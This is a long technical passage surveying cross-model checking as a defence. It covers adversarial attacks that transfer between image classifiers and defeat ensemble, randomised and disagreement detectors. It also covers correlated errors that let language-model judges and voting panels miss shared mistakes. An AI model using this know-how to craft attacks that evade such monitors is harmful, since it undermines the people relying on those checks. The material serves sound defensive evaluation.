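Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured any-error transfer between vision transformers (ViT), ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks pretrained on a very large image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, attacked one model with three methods, and recorded the highest error rate that any method caused in the other. On CIFAR-10, the attacks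 could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

| Attack made on | ViT-L-16 wrong | BiT-101x3 wrong | ResNet-56 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 11.8% | 85.9% |

Where the row and column are for the same model, the attack used a separately trained copy of it. Those attacks worked 86% to 100% of the time, so a checking model that differs only in its random seed gives almost no guarantee of a correct answer under attack. Attacks between different kinds of model worked 5% to 45% of the time.

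How often attacks transfer also depends on which model they target. Attacks on the transformer fooled the BiT model 44.7% of the time, but attacks on the BiT model fooled the transformer only 13.7% of the time. A defender who expects attacks only on the primary model would do better to use the BiT model as the primary and the transformer as the check. The two are almost equally accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, at 98.7% and 99.1%.

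Architecture type does not fully explain these results. BiT-101x3 and ResNet-56 are both convolutional, yet attacks on either seldom fooled the other. On ImageNet, with a limit of about 6%, attacks on ResNet-50 fooled a small BiT model 55.3% of the time, while attacks on that BiT model fooled a larger BiT model 24.9% of the time. As with ordinary mistakes, the defender has to measure how often attacks on one model fool the other for each particular pair.

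### Protection without access, and its loss with access

Mahmood and colleagues then built a defence that picked one of two models, a large transformer or a large BiT model, at random for each input and used its answer. They had considered raising an alarm whenever the two models disagreed, but rejected this because such rules typically flag many unaltered images.

Their objection to the alarm is reasonable for ImageNet, where each model is wrong on about 15% of images and false alarms could affect up to 17% of the transformer's correct answers. The alarm would have been practical on CIFAR-10, where the BiT model's 1.3% error rate limits false alarms to about 1.3%.

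The defence helped considerably against attackers without access to the models. One attack could send 10,000 versions of each image to the system and see the answers. Compared with a single model, the pair raised accuracy under this attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of the gain may come from the random choice, because the same image can get different answers, which makes it harder to use those answers to guide the search.

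In a stronger test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training images and trained a substitute transformer on the system's answers. The pair was still right on 57% of the attacked images, 26.2 points more than a single model. The attack therefore fooled both models on at most 43% of the images, so a disagreement detector would have missed no more than that, and probably fewer, because some of the wrong labels would have differed.

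With full access to both models, an attack aimed at both together succeeded on most images. The published success rates apply to a randomly picked model, but they also limit how often both models were wrong. If an attack fools both, it always succeeds, and if it fools only one, it succeeds half the time. With a for the success rate:

2a − 1 ≤ share of images on which both are wrong ≤ a

| Dataset | Success against a randomly picked model | Both models wrong |
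|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0% | 48.0% to 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.4% | 68.8% to 84.4% |
| ImageNet | 91.8% | 83.6% to 91.8% |

On ImageNet, attacks on the transformer alone fooled the BiT model only 26.3% of the time, which gave no indication that attacks aimed at both models would more than triple that rate.

The attack was designed only to cause errors, so nobody knows how often the models gave the same wrong label. A disagreement detector would have caught the errors where their labels differed, but an attacker who knew about the detector would have tried to make the models agree on a wrong label. A similar tactic had already increased the share of errors that Bagnall and colleagues' detector missed.

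Full access also lets an attacker cause false alarms. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked models one at a time, the strongest methods reduced every model to 0% accuracy. An attacker who has the checking model can therefore make only that model misread a sign, and the car will slow down even though the primary model was right.

### Training models to make different mistakes

If separately trained models share weak points, a defender can try to remove them by training the models together. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) rewarded the models in an ensemble for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong labels. On a "20" sign, every model should still favour "20", but one might have "70" as its second choice and another "stop". An attack that pushes both away from "20" should then lead them to different labels,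 which a disagreement detector can flag.

The method does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because it does not change the top label. With five small ResNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images was 93.8%, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Under Projected Gradient Descent with a limit of 1% of the brightness range, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.2%, and under the single-step FGSM attack at 2% it rose from 42.0% to 58.4%.

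Pang and colleagues also reported success in using the members' diversity to detect attacks strong enough to fool the ensemble nearly every time. However, standard attacks of this kind are designed to cause errors, not to hide disagreement among the members.

The gains did not hold up under stronger tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including the ensemble of Pang and colleagues, and circumvented them all. Nearly all of the original papers had already reported adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues listed only one weakness in the ensemble's original evaluation, which was how the attacks searched for errors. Depending on the defence, such a search may need more steps, more repetitions or a different method.

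*TRS* retested the same training method. Accuracy under FGSM was 58.8%, almost exactly what Pang and colleagues had found, so the retrained ensemble seems to be a faithful copy. But with 50 steps of Projected Gradient Descent, accuracy was only 9.0% at the 1% limit and 0.1% at 2%, because the models' different second choices had made errors harder to find without removing them.

### Similar gradients and rough models

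*TRS* explains transfer through gradients. The loss is high when a model gives the right label a low probability. The gradient of the loss has one number per pixel, which is how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss most.

The usual measure of similarity between two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways. If two models' gradients are similar, a change that harms one model also harms the other.

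A model is smooth if its gradient changes little from one image to a slightly different one. Without smoothness, perpendicular gradients give no protection, because two models' decision boundaries can lie close together yet zigzag so that they face different directions at almost every point. An attack that crosses one boundary then soon crosses the other.

For same-error transfer, *TRS* proves an upper bound:

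P(both give the attacker's label) ≤ (L_f + L_g) / [L_min − ε × B × (1 + √((1 + ρ)/2)) − β × ε²]

- L_f and L_g are the models' average losses on unaltered images.
- L_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on an unaltered image, leaving out images to which that label really belongs.
- ε (epsilon) is the length of the largest allowed change.
- B is the greatest length of any gradient.
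- ρ (rho) is the greatest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any image.
- β (beta) limits how fast the gradients change, so a smoother model has a smaller β.

The bound holds only if the part in square brackets is positive. It implies that accurate models rarely make the same mistake under a small attack if their gradients are small, dissimilar and slow to change.

Take invented values of 0.2 for L_f + L_g, 5 for L_min, 0.5 for ε and 4 for B. A loss of 5 means that the model gives the attacker's label a probability of about 0.7%. The bound is then:

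| Smoothness | Identical gradients (ρ = 1) | Perpendicular gradients (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 27% | 15% |
| β = 3 | 80% | 24% |
| β = 6 | No bound | No useful bound (over 100%) |

There is also a lower bound, which *TRS* simplifies to:

P(both give the attacker's label) ≥ C − k × √(1 − ρ_min)

Here ρ_min is the smallest similarity between the gradients, and C and k are positive numbers that depend on the attack and on each model separately. If the gradients are similar everywhere, some transfer is unavoidable. Smoother models bring the two bounds closer together, which makes gradient similarity a better predictor of transfer but does not make two similar models safe.

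The term √((1 + ρ)/2) is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. For perpendicular gradients it is 0.71, so a change aimed halfway between them has 71% of the effect on each model that it would have if aimed at that model alone. If both models are perfectly smooth and have gradients of equal length, an attacker with full access can harm both as much as a direct attack harms one with a change only about 1.4 times as large. Opposite gradients would leave no direction that harms both, but *TRS* avoids training for them because the two models would then contradict each other.

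The formulas do not give a defender a usable guarantee, because nobody can check the gradients on every possible image and a single ambiguous sign can make the bound useless. If a model gives "70" a probability of 30% on one dirty "20" sign, L_min is at most 1.2, and the part in brackets becomes negative in the example above.

They do predict what training should aim for. *TRS* trained small ensembles on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with full access, using 50 steps of Projected Gradient Descent:

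| Training | Accuracy at the 1% limit | Accuracy at the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissimilar gradients, smooth at the training images | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Dissimilar gradients, smooth around the training images as well | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Dissimilar gradients alone did not help, as the theory predicts. Even the best version of the ensemble misclassified about 85% of images when an attacker could change each pixel by 2%. These error rates are for the ensemble's combined answer, so some of the errors might still have raised an alarm.

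Alam and colleagues' detector directly targets same-error transfer. In one version, they cut each training image into blocks, shuffle the blocks and train the checking model on the result. The gradients of the two models then look very different on the example images. Dissimilar gradients failed in *TRS*, which is a reason not to rely on this visual difference, and Alam and colleagues rightly also test an attacker who aims at both models.

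### Transfer in 2026

The low transfer rates of 2021 depended on the attacks of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. The attacks altered 1,000 images and could change each pixel by up to about 6% of the brightness range. Most used only ResNet-50 to craft the changes, and the benchmark then tested the altered images on models the attacker had not seen.

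The table compares a basic multi-step attack with two newer methods, OPS and L2T. The middle columns count any error, and the last counts only the label that the attacker chose in advance:

| Model that the attacker had not seen | Basic attack, any error | OPS, any error | L2T, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 36.5% | 98.8% | 80.5% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 17.7% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
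| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 90.6% | 41.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 14.4% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Mahmood and colleagues had found 23.8% any-error transfer from ResNet-50 to a similar vision transformer, with nearly the same limit on changes. It is therefore no longer true that any-error attacks rarely transfer, at least between these models. Much of the earlier protection existed because the attacks fitted one model too closely.

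Making models give the same wrong label is still harder than just making them wrong. OPS made ViT wrong on 90.6% of images, but could make it give a chosen label on only 13.0%. L2T did better with a chosen label, and ResNet-50 gave that label every time. With ResNet-50 as the primary model, a detector that compares labels would therefore miss 41.5% of the L2T attacks if ViT were the check and 93.6% if Visformer were.

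The same results show that the third premise is false for many images. An attacker without access to ViT still found small changes that made both models give the same wrong label on 41.5% of images. An attacker with full access could presumably find more.

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with their correct labels, makes a checking model more resistant to some of these methods. L2T made an adversarially trained model output the attacker's chosen label on only 0.2% of images, although OPS did so on 45.2%. But the model made errors on about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks, probably because it misclassifies many of them without an attack. If so, using it as a checking model would raise false alarms on a large share of the primary model's correct answers.

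### Random and secret checking models

A defender can keep several checking models and pick one at random for each input. Suppose there are ten, and an altered sign makes six of them give the attacker's label. A randomly picked model misses the attack 60% of the time, while running all ten catches it every time because the other four give a different label. Random choice never catches more attacks than running the whole pool and raising an alarm at any difference, but it takes less computation and causes fewer false alarms.

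Random choice works less well when an attacker can try repeatedly. In the example, an attacker with three tries has a 94% chance of going undetected at least once. If the defender blocks the attacker after the first alarm, the chance of getting through undetected never exceeds 60%, the chance for a single try. An altered traffic sign gives the attacker many tries at once, because every passing car makes its own random choice, and about six in ten would misread the sign.

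Choosing a model at random does little against an attacker who knows the whole pool. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way to attack a randomised defence by targeting its average behaviour. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a pair of models that used random choice, with full access to both, and succeeded 74% to 92% of the time.

Keeping the checking model secret helps if the attacker can't guess what kind of model it is, but hiding only the weights doesn't help, since attacks on separately trained copies of the same architecture worked 86% to 100% of the time. A defender who downloads a popular public model should assume that the attacker has tried it too.

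An attacker can also prepare for several possible checking models at once. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a common attack on ResNet-50 alone made ViT wrong on 14.5% of images and Swin on 28.1%. Aiming the attack at four convolutional networks together raised those rates to 32.2% and 65.3%, although ViT and Swin are both transformers. The same approach had a 0.0% success rate against ViT when the attack had to produce a chosen label, so keeping the checking model secret still has some value when the attacker needs both models to make the same error.

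A secret gives less protection as outsiders learn more from the system. If the system reveals every alarm, an attacker can send many altered images and find out which ones pass. The defender should therefore limit how many tries an attacker gets and how much each one reveals. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but the defender should know what the detector would miss if the secret got out.

### What a fair test requires

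A fair test gives at least one attacker full access to the primary model, the checking models and the alarm threshold. The attack should count as a success only if the primary model is wrong and the alarm does not go off. An attack designed to cause errors of any kind may fail only because it was not also designed to avoid the alarm. A detector that compares probabilities needs its own attack, because getting the models to agree on a label may not be enough to evade it.

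Testers should fit an adaptive attack to the particular defence they are testing. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. They argue that this fitting cannot be automated. Testers should also try several search methods, because a defence can make gradients misleading without removing the errors. They should increase the number of steps until more steps no longer help the attack.

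An ensemble should be tested separately against attackers without full access to its models. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original tests of Pang and colleagues' ensemble used only full-access attacks, although a real fall in transfer should also defeat attackers who train a substitute model. *TRS* tested such attackers with 18 attempts on each image and counted a success if any attempt worked. This rule is sensible if the attacker can try more than once, but a defender who blocks senders after an alarm should also report how often an attack gets through before the first alarm.

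The choice of attacks can make a weak detector look strong. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer transfer methods did worse than an older one under the same conditions. They also recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing, because rounding the pixel values may weaken an attack. A detector's results should include its miss rate at several attack strengths and its false-alarm rate on ordinary images at the same threshold. They should also include results for the primary model alone and for a second copy trained from another seed.

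## Shared errors among separately built language models

Two models can fail on the same input even without an attacker. This matters especially for language models because few defenders can afford to train their own. Most pay a company for access, and the obvious checking model is one from a different company. But the large developers all train on much of the same public internet, so their models may have learned the same mistakes.

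### Matching errors on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed recorded answers from two public model leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, they calculated the share of questions both got wrong on which the two gave the same wrong answer. This share is s in the earlier formulas.

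| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

A detector that compares labels would therefore miss 42% or 60% of an average pair's coincident failures.

Some pairs share errors far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. A defender who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

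They also ran a regression to estimate how much each property of a pair changes the matching rate while the others stay fixed. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company adds 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. On HELM, a shared company adds only 2.2 points, but accuracy has a much larger effect than on Hugging Face. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted matching rate rises from 60% to 74% on HELM and from 40% to 45% on Hugging Face. A defender who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore lose more diversity by choosing accurate models than they gain by using a second company.

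### A second model as judge

A defender can also ask the checking model whether the primary model's answer is right. In the simplest version, which Kim and colleagues tested, the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. A model's judged accuracy is then the share of questions on which it matches the judge, or in other words raises no alarm. Questions that both get right count equally towards judged and true accuracy, so:

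judged accuracy − true accuracy = misses − false alarms

Misses and false alarms here are shares of all questions. If a model is right on 70% of questions and matches the judge on 78%, misses outnumber false alarms by 8 in every 100 questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. So a checking model tends to produce more misses than false alarms when it is stronger than the primary model, and more false alarms than misses when it is weaker.

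Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity, as measured by CAPA on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Better models also earn higher marks, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

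As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Judges also favoured similar models from other families, so using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily avoid this bias.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is:

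effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

The estimated number of independent votes can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges, no matter how many judges a defender adds. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product descriptions, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. The ceiling is then 1.9 votes for a single family and 2.9 if every judge comes from a different family, so mixing families raises it by about one vote. That gain may not hold elsewhere. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)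 estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and finds no simple explanation for their shared errors in family, prompt style or training seed.

### What a matching error can mean

A shared error can come from the test rather than from a weakness in the models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the keys of MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, had carried over unchanged into later tests. Matching errors on several tests may therefore come from one faulty key.

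Models are also more likely to choose some wrong options than others. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), all 60 models failed the same 15 questions. Most of these questions asked for the best answer, which was one major cause of the failures. Another was that the options were very similar.

A third explanation is that the same questions are hard for different models. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, and their remaining errors fall on a small set of hard ones.

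Models can even share a bias toward certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found that the strongest shared pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, followed the letter rather than the content. But the pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between good models.

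Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options. They asked 38 models the questions of ten tests, five times each. For each pair, they took all comparisons in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated what that share would be by chance, using the other 36 models:

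expected share = [e_f × e_g / (e_f + e_g − e_f × e_g)] × h

The part in brackets is the chance that both models are wrong if at least one is, assuming their errors are independent. The factor h is how often two of the other models' wrong answers to the same question match, averaged over questions.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 50% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 30%. Let h be the chance that two independent wrong answers are the same. With four options and evenly spread errors, h is 33%, and the models would be expected to share a wrong answer on 8% of questions by chance. If one wrong option is tempting enough to raise h to 60%, the expected share rises to 15%. The corrected score, calculated from the observed and expected shares in the same way as κ, then drops from 0.24 to 0.18.

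After this correction, the models still matched more often than chance. Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs would match this often. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts in pairs. A compression program stores a repeated pattern only once, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They subtracted the part of this saving that scrambled copies of the texts also produced.

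Pairs of models whose texts had less in common shared fewer errors on all ten tests, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A defender could use this method to shortlist checking models without an answer key. But the average rank correlation was only −0.22, so the shortlist would still need testing.

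As with image classifiers, the uncorrected rate of shared errors determines how many errors cross-checking misses. The only exception is when the answer key is faulty and marks the right answer as wrong, since models agreeing on the right answer shouldn't raise an alarm.

### Forecasts and estimates

Tests without answer options have no tempting wrong choices, but they have other problems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all at least a generation old by then, for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

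This figure exaggerates what the models have in common, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and that each of two models gives an average probability of 70% to those that do and 30% to those that don't. Around these averages, their forecasts vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between their errors is then:

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69

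Most of the 0.77 correlation could therefore arise even if the models shared nothing except uncertainty about the future. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would avoid this problem. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. The researchers also audited the answer key and flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes. Removing these items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

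*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compared models' predictions with scientific measurements on 100 tasks. On 81 of them, the models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements. Noise in the measurements may account for part of this, because it lowers every model's score without affecting the agreement between models. The models still tended to score better on tasks where they agreed more, but on one cancer task, eleven model configurations agreed at 0.90 and scored only 0.27 on average.

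### Programs written by different models

Programs are easier to check than forecasts because researchers can run them on as many inputs as they like. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for running and correcting their own code. They used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, for 69 attempts at the 1986 specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

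Twenty-seven programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by a factor of three, from 387 to 131, compared with a factor of 19 for programs written by people. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average.

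Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

Using different agent products did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. When two programs fail on the same input, they will usually produce the same wrong output, and comparing them will then not reveal the error.

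In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested more tasks but used fewer inputs for each. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty with extreme or unusual inputs.

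If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independence predicts F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures. The study's score, Z, is the excess over this number divided by its standard deviation, so zero means independence. The average Z was 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on unusual ones. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that unusual inputs make failures more alike, but most of the increase comes from running twice as many unusual tests as ordinary ones. Z rises with the number of tests because it equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1). The correlations are roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on unusual ones.

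To measure what the overlap costs, they defined redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A program, or a vote among programs, counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Effectiveness is the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting achieves. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44, which implies that reliability would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

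| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped the most. The choice of models also mattered, since programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.69 with five versions. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98.

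The absolute figures need some caution. The study's counts imply that only about 68% of the programs that survived the first filter passed every test, well below 0.88. Averaging by problem may explain the difference. The independence baseline also assumes that all tests are equally hard, so a few difficult tests are enough to push effectiveness below 1, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

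Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and not the arrangement of the values in it. A detector may still catch a shared fault when the failure patterns differ, because two programs that fail on different inputs will disagree. The researchers didn't record how often wrong outputs matched, so their results don't give a miss rate.

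### Whether better models share more errors

Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular language models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same on their leaderboards. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, although programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

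These results can all be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs fail the same tests, whether or not their outputs match. The miss rate depends on both of these frequencies.

Suppose two weaker models are each wrong on 30% of questions, are both wrong on 15%, and give the same wrong answer on half of those. The detector then misses 25% of the primary model's errors. Two stronger models might each be wrong on 10% of questions, both be wrong on 4%, and give the same wrong answer on 70% of those, for a miss rate of 28%. The stronger pair has a higher miss rate but fewer undetected errors in total, 2.8% of all questions compared with 7.5%.

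A faulty answer key can also make better models look more alike. Take 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key, and suppose that both models give the right answer on those 20. On the questions with a correct key, wrong answers match 40% of the time:

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both really wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Same answer among those | 80 | 8 |
| Both marked wrong because of the key | 20 | 20 |
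| Matching rate in the published data | 100 of 220 (45%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The models' real errors are no more alike in the second column than in the first. No study has corrected for every alternative explanation:

| Study | Corrects for | Leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Number of options; accuracy, in the regression | Tempting options, wrong keys, a harder remainder |
| Goel and colleagues | Number of options and accuracy | Tempting options, wrong keys, a harder remainder |
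| Tieman and Markou | Tempting options and accuracy; wrong keys in part | Probably a harder remainder |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Wrong keys, through an audit | A harder remainder |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Number of failures; unusual tests, by separating them | Other differences in difficulty |

There is good evidence that capable models often choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests. The evidence that capability itself makes them share more flaws is much weaker, and the results for programs suggest that the pattern doesn't hold for every task.

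### Comparing free-text answers

Answers to a multiple-choice test can be compared by checking whether the letters match. Most people use language models without a list of options, and two answers with the same meaning may then have no words in common. If one model writes "0.5" and the other writes "one half", a plain text comparison would raise an alarm even though both are right, so the defender first needs to test whether the answers mean the same thing.

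The right test for whether two answers agree depends on the task. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, and another language model can judge whether two prose answers imply each other. A test that only measures how similar two texts look is unsafe, because small differences in wording can matter a great deal, as with "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg".

The equivalence test also makes errors. If both models answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the test wrongly judges 5% of those answer pairs to be different, it adds 40 false alarms. If it wrongly treats different answers as equivalent, it hides errors that the second model had exposed. Long answers are hard to compare for the same reason as images with many objects, because two models can agree on the main point and differ on a detail. The defender has to decide which claims matter before counting disagreements.

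Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid comparing two texts. The checking model reads the primary model's answer and computes how probable it finds each successive token, a word or part of a word. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is high when the checking model finds the answer improbable:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

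If the checking model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Calculating perplexity takes a single pass, and the checking model doesn't have to generate a second answer. Gorbett and Jana warn that a correct answer can get a high perplexity because its wording is unexpected.

### Disagreement as an error detector

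*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of misses. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the same problems separately. Liu checked mathematical answers for equality and compared multiple-choice answers by letter.

Suppose a system uses the panel's most common answer and raises an alarm unless all four models agree. It then misses an error only when all four give the same wrong answer. Liu's figures imply these miss rates:

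| Test | Most common answer wrong | All four give the same wrong answer | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

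The high rate on GSM8K may partly reflect faulty answer keys, since *Auditing LLM Benchmarks* also lists errors in that test. The two AIME tests have only 60 questions in total, so the true rate of unanimous errors could still be as high as about 5%.

Another reason to doubt the GPQA result is that the panel answered only 37% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and developers usually report far higher scores for models of this generation. If the system often failed to read answers or cut them short, those answers would rarely match, and the measured rate of unanimous errors would be too low.

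Liu also derived a formula for the share of questions on which M models all give the same wrong answer:

unanimous error = m^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, E averages over questions, and m is the chance that a model that answers wrongly gives the most common wrong answer. Averaging over questions extends Eckhardt and Lee's calculation to more than two versions. With an average accuracy of 80%, an error correlation of 0.4 and an m of 70%, the formula predicts that two models give the same wrong answer on 5.1% of questions and four models on 1.2%. Its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, but on OlympiadBench it predicted 2.2% and the actual rate was 4.0%.

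Asking one model several times is simpler than using four models, but it catches fewer errors. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, choosing among the same candidate answers by cross-model agreement was 56.7% accurate, while a vote among one model's repeated answers was 36.7% accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. An exploratory comparison found that GPT models and two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, so adding a model from a second company would not have caught all of these errors.

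False alarms are harder to find in the published results. Gorbett and Jana report only AUC, and their seven models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, from families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. But when a detector gives only two results, alarm or no alarm, the AUC determines the sum of the two error rates:

miss rate + false-alarm rate = 2 × (1 − AUC)

For plain disagreement between the two models' answers, the average AUC was 0.76 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 0.90 on GSM8K. The miss rate and false-alarm rate therefore add up to about 49% on MMLU and 20% on GSM8K, compared with 100% for random alarms. The AUC doesn't show how each sum divides into misses and false alarms, which a defender needs to know to assess the detector's drawbacks.

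Cross-model perplexity did almost as well as plain disagreement on MMLU, with an AUC of 0.75, but reached only 0.62 on GSM8K. It did worse than guessing when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. The AUC there was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty.
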